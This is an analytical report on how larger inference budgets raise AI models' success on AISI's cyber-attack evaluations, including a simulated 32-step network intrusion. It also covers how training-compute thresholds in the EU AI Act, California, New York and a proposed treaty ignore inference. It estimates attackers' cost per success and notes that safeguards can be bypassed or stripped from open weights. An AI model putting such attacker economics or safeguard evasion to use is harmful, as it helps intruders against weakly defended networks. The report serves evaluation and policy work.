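Few customers would pay thousands of dollars for compute on a single job, but someone planning a valuable break-in might. The effect of that spending is easiest to check in cybersecurity, because a simulated attack either works or fails. AISI has tested models on such attacks with budgets from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens.

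### Success rates by budget

AISI runs two kinds of cybersecurity test. A narrow task checks one skill, and the model passes by retrieving a hidden string. The easiest narrow tasks suit a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest require about ten years of experience. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a chain of steps.

Larger budgets used to make little difference on these tests, because models lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this changed with models released around November 2025. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and its partner, the security company Irregular, allowed 1,000 turns. Newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less. Success rose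 roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. For about 8 percent of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they analyzed on the narrow tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models again had greater reach, by 49 points on a task of average difficulty, and needed about a quarter as many output tokens per solution.

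AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

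No model has finished the 20-hour exercise on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

### How the budget changes the verdict

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon on the narrow tasks, meaning how long an expert would need for tasks the model completes 80 percent of the time. At the frontier, the estimate is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who saw only the 2-hour estimate might conclude that the model can handle only short jobs, when with the larger budget it can do more than a day's skilled work.

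The 14-hour figure is the less certain of the two. In May 2026, AISI said that the longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours and that only six tasks take eight hours or more. It also said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, recent models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. Some models have finished the 20-hour range, so work of this length is possible, but they succeeded less than 80 percent of the time.

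The token budget also affects how fast the frontier appears to move. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons measured with 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, AISI finds a trend about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens. If that describes the slope on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time falls from 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, and horizons would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

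AISI keeps the low cap so that it can compare models across years. McFadyen and colleagues argue that high and low budgets are both informative, since they show what a well-funded attacker and someone with little money could each do. Goemans and colleagues similarly want developers to ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan".

At current prices, even a poorly funded attacker could afford either the 2.5-million-token or the 50-million-token budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly \$85. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost about \$2 and 50 million about \$43. Tests at the smaller budget therefore underestimate what such an attacker can do.

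### What a persistent attacker pays

An attacker who keeps trying pays on average

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

AISI puts the cost of an attempt at a narrow task under the 50-million-token limit at around \$10 on average and under \$60 at most. If 5 percent of attempts succeed, each success costs about \$200 at the average price and up to \$1,200 at the highest. If 30 percent succeed, each success costs about \$33 to \$200. Irregular's costs run from under \$1 for easy tasks to nearly \$100 for a few hard ones.

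A larger budget raises both the cost of an attempt and its chance of success. Suppose the success rate follows the logarithmic pattern, $s(T) = b \ln(T/T_0)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $T_0$ the budget below which nothing succeeds. If each attempt uses its whole budget at a price of $c$ per token, the cost per success is

$$\frac{cT}{b \ln(T/T_0)}$$

which is lowest at $T = eT_0$, about 2.7 times the budget at which successes begin. Beyond that point, the success rate keeps rising but each success costs more. AISI offers a hypothetical model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. The table fits the curve to those two points and uses the \$85 price.

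| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | \$1.70 | \$34 |
| 3 million | 8% | \$2.55 | \$31 |
| 10 million | 18% | \$8.50 | \$49 |
| 50 million | 30% | \$42.50 | \$142 |
| 100 million | 35% | \$85 | \$240 |

AISI and Irregular also found that, on their difficult tasks, cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Because successful attempts end early, the budget with the lowest cost per success is somewhat higher than the formula gives.

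The smallest budget suits attackers who don't care which tasks succeed. The success rate is an average over tasks, and at 3 million tokens the successes are mostly on easy ones. Someone with a particular hard target may have no chance at that budget, however many times they try. Large budgets therefore matter most to attackers who have chosen a specific victim, and who probably also expect to gain the most from a success.

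The Last Ones gives the best available estimate of the cost of a whole attack, but AISI has published run costs for only four models, and none of them is reported to have finished the range. The next table therefore assumes that the models that did finish cost \$85 per run, the same as Opus. The 7-in-10 row shows the best closed model in a later joint test with the US government.

| Attempts that finished the range | Average cost per success | Cost of a 95 percent chance |
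|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | \$850 | \$2,465 |
| 3 in 10 | \$283 | \$765 |
| 6 in 10 | \$142 | \$340 |
| 7 in 10 | \$121 | \$255 |

An expert working for 20 hours at \$120 an hour, the rate Ord used for a software engineer, would cost \$2,400. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts is cheaper than that expert if each run costs less than \$720, so it could compete even at eight times Opus's price per token. With one success in ten, the limit is \$240, but this estimate is very uncertain. One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.25 to 45 percent, so the cost per success could be anywhere from \$190 to \$34,000.

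These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a training run. The \$200 million that Epoch AI used as an example of pretraining spending would pay for over two million attempts at \$85. In FLOP, 100 million tokens from a trillion-parameter model take at most $2 \times 10^{20}$, about 1/100,000 of the $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ that Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4. An attacker doesn't need to be able to train a model, but does need access to one that somebody has trained well enough, because the cost per success is undefined for a model that never succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on the range long before the end, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its abilities.

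### Targets that defend themselves

The range has no active defenders or security tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. An attacker can therefore fail nine times and try again without consequence. On a real network, defenders may respond to a failed attempt by closing the way in.

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt alerts a defender who then shuts the attacker out for good. With unlimited money, the chance of ever succeeding is

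$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

In the range, $d = 0$, so an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. If half of all failures end the attack ($d = 0.5$), an attacker with $p = 0.3$ succeeds 46 percent of the time, and one with $p = 0.1$ succeeds 18 percent of the time. Detection thus limits the chance of success from repeated attempts, much as a flawed verifier does. A better model raises this limit, but a bigger retry budget doesn't. An attacker can get around the limit by moving on to another victim.

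Two tests in more realistic environments suggest that $d$ is well above zero. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that current systems complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks but remain "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". The systems' results varied a lot from run to run, and they left warning signs when defences were active. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time against passive networks. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending it, one simulated network lost none of its 15 computers. On another, the defender tripled the time the attackers needed and cut the number of computers they took over by 45 percent.

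Attackers can also save money on targets that someone else has already weakened. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made earlier in the same system. Organisations that only partly clean up after a break-in may therefore face cheaper attacks than AISI's figures imply.

### Ord on copies and stolen weights

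Ord has argued since February 2025 that a shift from pretraining to inference changes who benefits from a powerful model. His Forethought essay emphasised how high running costs make a model less dangerous.

- A developer can use its training chips to run many copies of a finished model at once, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the number in the millions. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips run only 1 percent as many copies. A new model then has less immediate effect on the world.
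- Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) avoids the cost of training but still pays to run it. If inference costs dominate, the theft saves little.
- Open-weight models lose some of their importance for the same reason, since every user has to supply the computation.

In October, Ord (2025) repeated these points with less confidence in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, writing that inference scaling "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights and the benefits and risks of open models. He also added an objection to his own argument. Someone who wants high performance on a few tasks and doesn't need to run the model at scale can use heavy inference to raise a weaker model to the required level. More models then become dangerous in that person's hands, for example by helping them acquire information needed for chemical or biological weapons. The February essay had made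 a similar point about a few important tasks, but only as a problem for laws based on training compute.

How much a thief saves per task by stealing a model depends on how many tasks they run. Stealing a model that cost \$200 million to train saves a thief who runs a billion tasks only 20 cents per task, which matters little if inference costs several dollars per task. A thief who runs ten tasks saves \$20 million on each, so the inference cost hardly matters. High running costs therefore protect against a thief who wants to compete with the developer or run a large automated workforce, but offer almost no protection against one who wants to do a few harmful things.

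Such a person could often rent the model for a few dollars instead of stealing it. The advantage of stolen or downloaded weights is then freedom from the developer's refusals and monitoring. Ord's cost argument doesn't cover this advantage, which may be most of the weights' value for misuse.

How much heavy inference can improve a weaker model has to be measured. The February essay suggests treating each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. Using a thousand times the inference compute on one task would then be equivalent to about 126 times the pretraining compute. Ord warns that many methods stop improving well before that point.

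### How far open-weight models trail

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months, though AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

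The lag did not depend on the budget. When AISI raised the limit 20-fold, to 50 million tokens, and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models as before. Goemans and colleagues worry that inference shrinks the gap between open and closed models, but the gap did not shrink here, where both sides got the larger budget. The misuse argument is about an open model with a large budget and a closed model with a small one, and AISI does not report that comparison for the narrow tasks.

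On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, despite having up to 100 million tokens available. Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. Four closed models had finished the range by then, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

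The size of the lag depends on the measure. Kimi K3 finished the range about three months after Mythos Preview first did. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 averaged by Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. For overall capability, CAISI compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

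Some companies report a smaller gap. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models. Their benchmarks cover investigating incidents and finding flaws, but not carrying out an attack from start to finish. Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. If true, the small lag depends partly on the American companies' large training runs, as with the distilled models in the earlier experiments.

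AISI estimates that these open models cost less to run than Opus. A 100-million-token run would cost \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with \$85 for Opus. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost \$6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost \$15.17. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' list prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so the actual costs may differ. Still, one would expect the open models to cost more if they had caught up by using far more computation than their closed rivals. The progress from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 also seems to come more from better training than from longer runs, since both had the same limit.

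The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Ord's misuse point. With extra computation, an open model that can sometimes do a task will eventually do it, at a cost of hundreds of dollars. Extra computation has not yet made an open model that is several months behind as capable as the best closed one.

### Why biology may differ

Cybersecurity is close to the ideal case for inference scaling because a model can try something, see within seconds whether it worked, and try again. In AISI's cyber tests, the models also found out whether they had succeeded. An intruder usually knows this too, so such feedback is more realistic in cyber tests than on academic questions.

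In biology, many of the checks that matter are laboratory experiments, which take time, skill and money. If each attempt costs $c$ in tokens and $w$ to test, the cost per success is

$$\frac{c + w}{p}$$

In security, $w$ is close to zero, so cheaper tokens directly lower the cost of a success. Suppose instead that the tokens cost \$10, the test costs \$5,000 and $p$ is 5 percent. A success then costs \$100,200 on average, and free tokens would save only \$200. Without any test, the extra attempts are wasted.

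AISI expects smaller gains from extra computation where feedback is missing, slow or noisy, and cites the flat scores on HealthBench. But HealthBench measures medical advice, so it provides little evidence about laboratory work. AISI also says the results of its open-weight study can't be extended to other capabilities.

This weakens Ord's choice of example more than his reasoning. Someone seeking dangerous biological knowledge needs facts the model may never have learned, and longer reasoning has helped least on questions that depend on knowledge. A better-trained model would probably increase that risk more than a larger token budget for an old one. But longer reasoning might help with planning or with steps that software can check, and the cyber results can't show how much.

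### Who gains

Well-funded attackers gain from high budgets, but their advantage is less exclusive than officials once expected. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) earlier forecast that, up to 2027, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, while other groups would mostly reuse commercial and open models. The forecast may still be right about well-defended targets, which require expertise, good data and patience. But the models those other groups can reuse can now occasionally complete attacks on small, weakly defended networks, once someone has given the models access.

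Defenders can buy the same computation. Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that a system is secure only if its defenders use more tokens to find its flaws than attackers use to exploit them. A simple calculation is somewhat more favorable to defenders. Suppose a defender and an attacker search independently for a flaw with the same budget, and each fails to find it with probability $q$. The attacker benefits only if it finds the flaw and the defender does not, which happens with probability $q(1-q)$, or at most one in four. If each side makes ten independent attempts, each with a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw, that probability is under 3 percent.

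A system with many hidden flaws gives the attacker many such chances, which supports Breunig's conclusion. But defenders can often see their own source code, their searches don't set off alarms, and a single fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. The cost of finding a flaw is then spread over many users, like the cost of a training run.

Defenders need more than tokens. UK government teams that used frontier models to look for flaws in their own software got the best results when they gave the models narrow tasks within a structured process and kept a human expert involved in anything important. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with NCSC, also recommends using models to harden systems and improve threat detection. Better detection raises $d$, which limits attackers no matter how much they spend. Someone still has to install the fixes, so a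 small organisation without security staff may gain little from a cheap search for flaws.

Developers of hosted models keep some control over who can use a large budget. They can refuse requests, monitor use, ban accounts and withdraw a model. A long attack takes tens of millions of tokens, which leaves a long record on the developer's own computers. These controls fail when a user gets past the refusals. Goemans and colleagues note that such a user could draw out abilities the developer never found in testing.

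AISI points out that these options are permanently gone once a developer publishes the weights. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. In the joint test, Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them.

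If open models keep trailing closed ones by 4 to 7 months, organisations with access to the best closed models have about that long to find and fix the vulnerabilities those models can exploit before anyone can download a comparable model. AISI does not know whether open models will catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made an unusually large jump in April 2026.

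## Laws and policy studies: rules that count only training compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable AI models have mostly identified them by training compute, without counting the compute users later use for inference. A few hundred dollars of extra inference can determine whether a simulated attack succeeds, but it doesn't change which models the law covers.

Training compute has practical advantages as a test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that training compute roughly tracks capability, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can check it without seeing how a model works. This test also spares small companies, since only rich ones can afford a very large run.

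### What the laws count

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities.

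The Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this includes compute for work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The total therefore includes post-training and any inference a developer uses to write training data, but not inference after release.

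In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, published early in the year, Caputo (2025) doubted that this wording would capture what makes reasoning models capable. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines partly address this concern. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count all compute that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters, which would include reinforcement learning.

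California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act. Neither definition mentions inference after release.

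The laws differ on distillation. New York's original act also covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, but legislators removed that rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). EU regulators add the larger model's compute when they decide whether a distilled version counts as a general-purpose model.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also used $10^{26}$ FLOP as a threshold for reporting to the government, with a separate threshold for data centres capable of $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

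In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. The definitions in California and New York, which the survey leaves out, don't either. Inference can still matter once a model is covered, because, as Ord points out, the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, requires developers to account for inference compute. A developer therefore has to consider heavy use of a model only if the model's training compute has already crossed the threshold.

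Companies that only buy inference have no duties of this kind. In New York, businesses that use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for the result, but the usual test is the training compute used for the modification. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* puts the indicative threshold at one third of the original model's training compute.

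Turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 raised its score on the Capabilities Index by 6.6 points and took an estimated 18 percent more training compute, so another company doing the same work would have stayed well under the one-third threshold. The Commission could still hold that company responsible, because the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's capabilities. A company that ran an unmodified model for a thousand times longer would have used no training compute.

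### A model just below the threshold

Suppose one developer trains a model on $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and another uses ten times as much. On GPQA, the released models needed about 14 times as many tokens to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. If the larger model writes 10,000 tokens per answer, the smaller one needs about 144,000 to match it. At \$4 per million tokens, an answer from the smaller model costs 58 cents instead of 4. Only the developer of the larger model has to assess systemic risks, although a user can get equally good answers from the smaller one for another 54 cents each.

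In a more extreme example from Ord, a model trained on $10^{24}$ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute to perform like one trained on $10^{27}$. The table shows how much inference compute would close a gap of that size if the exchange rate stayed constant. The costs are again based on 10,000 tokens for the larger model and the same price per token.

| Rise in tokens per tenfold training gap | Rise for a 1,000-fold gap | Cost per answer |
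|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1,000 times | \$40 |
| 14.4 times (GPQA) | about 3,000 times | \$120 |
| 100 times | 1,000,000 times | \$40,000 |

Ord's figure lies within this range, but the evidence doesn't support a constant rate over three orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson expected gaps that large to close only where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm. Ord accepts that current methods often plateau, but says developers are learning to delay this. He cites o3, which could use 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. But o3 was also better trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much o1-mini itself could have improved with more inference compute.

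Some released models trained below a compute threshold already match models trained above it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about half the EU threshold's compute, and that GPT-4.5 used more than ten times as much as gpt-oss-120b. Yet gpt-oss-120b scores slightly higher on the Capabilities Index. Longer answers explain part of that result, as do better data and methods.

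Even a leading model may fall below the American thresholds. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5 is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which would put it outside the definitions in both states, although the range of estimates extends above $10^{26}$. OpenAI would still have duties for its larger models. A rough estimate from its chip count puts GPT-6 Astra at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, well over the threshold.

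### The case for keeping thresholds

Ruiloba Portilla argues that thresholds remain useful because training compute limits how much inference can add. If scores keep levelling off as they do in his data, each amount of training compute sets an upper limit on capability, and a developer who wants to exceed it has to use more training compute. He thinks this somewhat weakens Ord's example, but he also recommends that regulators take inference into account when they set thresholds.

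The limit is less firm than this suggests. Ruiloba Portilla left out repeated attempts followed by selection, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest tradeoff. The limit also rises over time, since newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores peak. A regulator who measures this year's limit for a $10^{25}$ FLOP model may therefore underestimate what developers can do with the same training compute next year.

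How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability. Inference has little effect on the first use, because the owner of the largest model can also buy more inference and so usually stays ahead. But a threshold meant to keep a particular dangerous ability under supervision fails once a model below it can reach that ability with an amount of inference someone will pay for.

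Erben and colleagues consider inference by users outside the scope of thresholds, because the thresholds apply to developers and users decide later how much inference to run. They add that regulators could combine training and inference compute for other purposes. This division of legal responsibility is reasonable, but it leaves open who should be responsible for what users do with a large amount of inference compute.

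### Gains after release

Goemans and colleagues (nine of the eleven work at Google DeepMind) argue that governing models one by one misses a growing share of progress. They call improvements that don't come from pretraining or standard post-training "non-model gains" and distinguish three sources of them.

- Inference gain comes from spending more compute on a task. DeepSeek reported that its V3.2 model beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
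- Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, prompts and teams of agents. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.
- Asset gain comes from resources that the developer lacks, such as classified data or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

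A developer who tests a model before release can't try every method users will later invent. The last two sources take little compute compared with pretraining, and once someone publishes a good way of organising agents, anyone can copy it. None of this adds to a model's training compute. If a law requires review of a model only when its developer trains it, a better method found later won't trigger another review.

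One objection is that the underlying model still limits capability, since most striking results have come from frontier models. Goemans and colleagues accept that frontier models may remain the most capable, but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level as the capability available to everyone rises. Ruiloba Portilla's data don't contradict this, because they concern which models score highest. AISI's cyber results support both positions. An open model several months behind the frontier stalled on a long attack despite a large budget, but raising the token limit let models solve some narrow tasks for the first time.

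### MIRI's proposed treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty that would stop companies from building superintelligence until someone can do so safely. Ruiloba Portilla describes the treaty's three limits.

| Training compute | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{22}$ FLOP | Developers must declare the run, get approval and accept oversight |
| Above $10^{23}$ FLOP of post-training | Prohibited |
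| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are far below those in current law. The largest permitted run would use about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. At the speed Epoch AI assumes for an H100 chip, 1,000 chips would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 20 days, and 100 chips would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about two days.

A low limit on training makes inference more important, because developers would have no other legal way to use most of their chips. If the exchange rate between training compute and tokens on GPQA held, a $10^{24}$ FLOP model would need about 200 times as many tokens to match one trained on $10^{26}$. Ruiloba Portilla's results on reasoning over long documents suggest a similar rate near the proposed limit, since models trained on $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained on ten times more compute.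 However, nobody has shown that the trade-off continues for two orders of magnitude on the kinds of task that MIRI worries about.

Better methods may be a larger problem for the treaty than inference. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about half the prohibited amount of compute, and the model still scores more than ten points above GPT-4 on the Capabilities Index. OpenAI may have used larger models to produce some of the model's training data, which the treaty would make harder for future developers. But a cap on compute does not keep capability at the level the same compute produced in 2023.

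The post-training limit addresses inference more directly, because models learn to use long chains of thought mainly through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to turn V3 into R1, six times the proposed limit. DeepSeek's published token counts imply a lower figure, close to $10^{23}$. On either estimate, the treaty would stop developers from doing much more reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did in early 2025, which would restrict how well new models could use large inference budgets.

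Limits on new training runs don't affect existing models. Anyone can already download gpt-oss-120b, which took almost five times the compute that the treaty would allow, and run it for as long as they like. For such models, the treaty would work only if returns diminish, as Ruiloba Portilla argues, but his data don't cover the repeated attempts and new agent designs that users could still try.

### Systems that outsiders never see

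Ord describes another scenario in which developers use most of the extra inference inside their own training programmes, repeating the cycle of heavy inference and distillation that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero. If this worked, capability could rise fast without public products giving longer answers.

The compute would count towards the EU threshold, because it is part of training. But Ord notes that the threshold only requires oversight when a company places the model on the EU market. A company could keep its best system for internal use and improve it for months while outsiders judged the state of the art by its older products. Governments would have less warning, and the public would suddenly encounter a much stronger system.

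Lawyers disagree about how far the EU Act covers AI systems that companies deploy internally. Ansari cites an analysis that finds it does apply to them, with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what this requires for inference. California's rule is more specific. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The reports are confidential and exempt from public records law, so officials would learn about a hidden system before the public did. The rule covers only companies whose models exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP, and officials see only what the company's own assessment contains.

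The amount of compute that counts also depends on whether regulators include discarded work. In the earlier distillation example, generating all the attempts took $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, but the roughly 1 percent that the developer kept took only $2 \times 10^{21}$. If the project were 100 times larger, counting every attempt would give $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, twice the EU threshold, while counting only the kept attempts would give a fiftieth of the threshold. Erben and colleagues describe this problem and suggest treating general-purpose synthetic data as a separate product, since a developer can store it and reuse it for other models. However, the recital explicitly includes synthetic data generation in the compute that counts.

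It is uncertain whether any developer has made the full loop work. Ord sees the lack of public successes with language models as a reason for caution. Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence circumstantial but finds the preconditions in place, since models are getting smaller and inference cheaper. He estimates that the cost of running Artificial Analysis's benchmarks at a given score falls 73-fold a year. Weighting the data differently gives 27-fold or 32,000-fold, so his estimate is good evidence that costs are falling but not of how fast. Ord recommends that companies disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans for improving them, which would help however they achieve the improvements.

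### What the remedies need

The main proposals rely on different kinds of information and control.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lower training thresholds | A reliable exchange rate | Better methods, models already released |
| Evaluation at several budgets | Testers with money, access and good methods | Methods invented after the test |
| Monitoring by compute providers | Customer checks and usage records in many countries | Models on privately owned chips |
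| Duties by revenue | A company that regulators can identify and reach | Small developers |
| Limits on access | Secure weights and a lead over open models | Anything an open model can do |

**Lower thresholds.** If cutting training compute by one order of magnitude takes $x$ orders of magnitude more inference, a regulator who expects users to multiply inference by $k$ would have to divide the threshold by

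$$k^{1/x}$$

With $k = 100$ and $x$ between 1 and 2, the EU threshold would fall from $10^{25}$ to between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Ord suggests keeping a high threshold for most models and adding a lower one, such as $10^{24}$ FLOP, for models post-trained for heavy inference. He worries that this would blur a clear rule. The distinction may also make little practical difference, because almost every leading model now has such training and would fall under the lower threshold.

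A lower threshold would also cover far more developers. Erben and colleagues estimate that a $10^{25}$ FLOP run costs about \$7 million, which implies about \$700,000 for $10^{24}$. They argue that the EU doesn't need to go that low, because the Commission can designate smaller models individually. The power to designate models only helps if someone has tested them.

A large developer can afford to test a model at several inference budgets. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, at \$85 an attempt, cost \$85,000, about 0.04% as much as a \$200 million training run. Goemans and colleagues want developers to repeat evaluations after release and to watch public leaderboards for new methods. They think forecasting is most promising for gains from inference, which often follow smooth curves, and less promising for gains from new agent designs.

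Whether a bad result has legal consequences depends on the jurisdiction. Ord notes that the EU could classify models by capability under the existing Act, while California could not. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 to exclude models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers it covers. A state department will make annual recommendations instead. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

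**Monitoring by compute providers.** Cloud companies could check customers' identities, look for signs of misuse in what they run, or flag unusual patterns of computation. Monitoring works best for training, because a $10^{25}$ FLOP run takes at least 50,000 times as much compute as a 100-million-token attack. The attack uses only 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary long programming job, so its size alone would not make it stand out. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest combining weak signals, such as suspicious content and a jump in use, before anyone inspects a customer's records. They acknowledge that privacy law and cost may rule this out.

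Location also makes oversight difficult. Erben and colleagues report that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe and that a determined customer could split work among providers. Ord adds that inference doesn't need one giant data centre, as a large training run does, so more companies can supply it and officials have more places to watch.

In a survey, Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference. At least one large provider already uses the basic technology for 15 of them, but the rating doesn't cover whether it would withstand someone trying to defeat it. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a state that runs its own models. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model, though controls on the platform that runs it may survive. The ratings involve a lot of judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating to five.

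**Duties by revenue.** A rule that applies to a whole company could cover its internal systems, its spending on inference and models of any size. California and New York have a revenue test of \$500 million a year, but a company counts as a large frontier developer only if it also has a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP. The revenue test therefore reduces the number of companies with the full set of duties. To close the inference gap, regulators would have to let revenue trigger duties without the compute test.

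Goemans and colleagues expect such rules to work poorly for open-weight models and scattered developers. They warn that compliance can become mere paperwork and that licensing could protect established companies from competition. A revenue rule works best in Ord's scenario of hidden internal systems, because the few companies able to build them are easy to find. It would do little about a person who runs a downloaded model 10,000 times.

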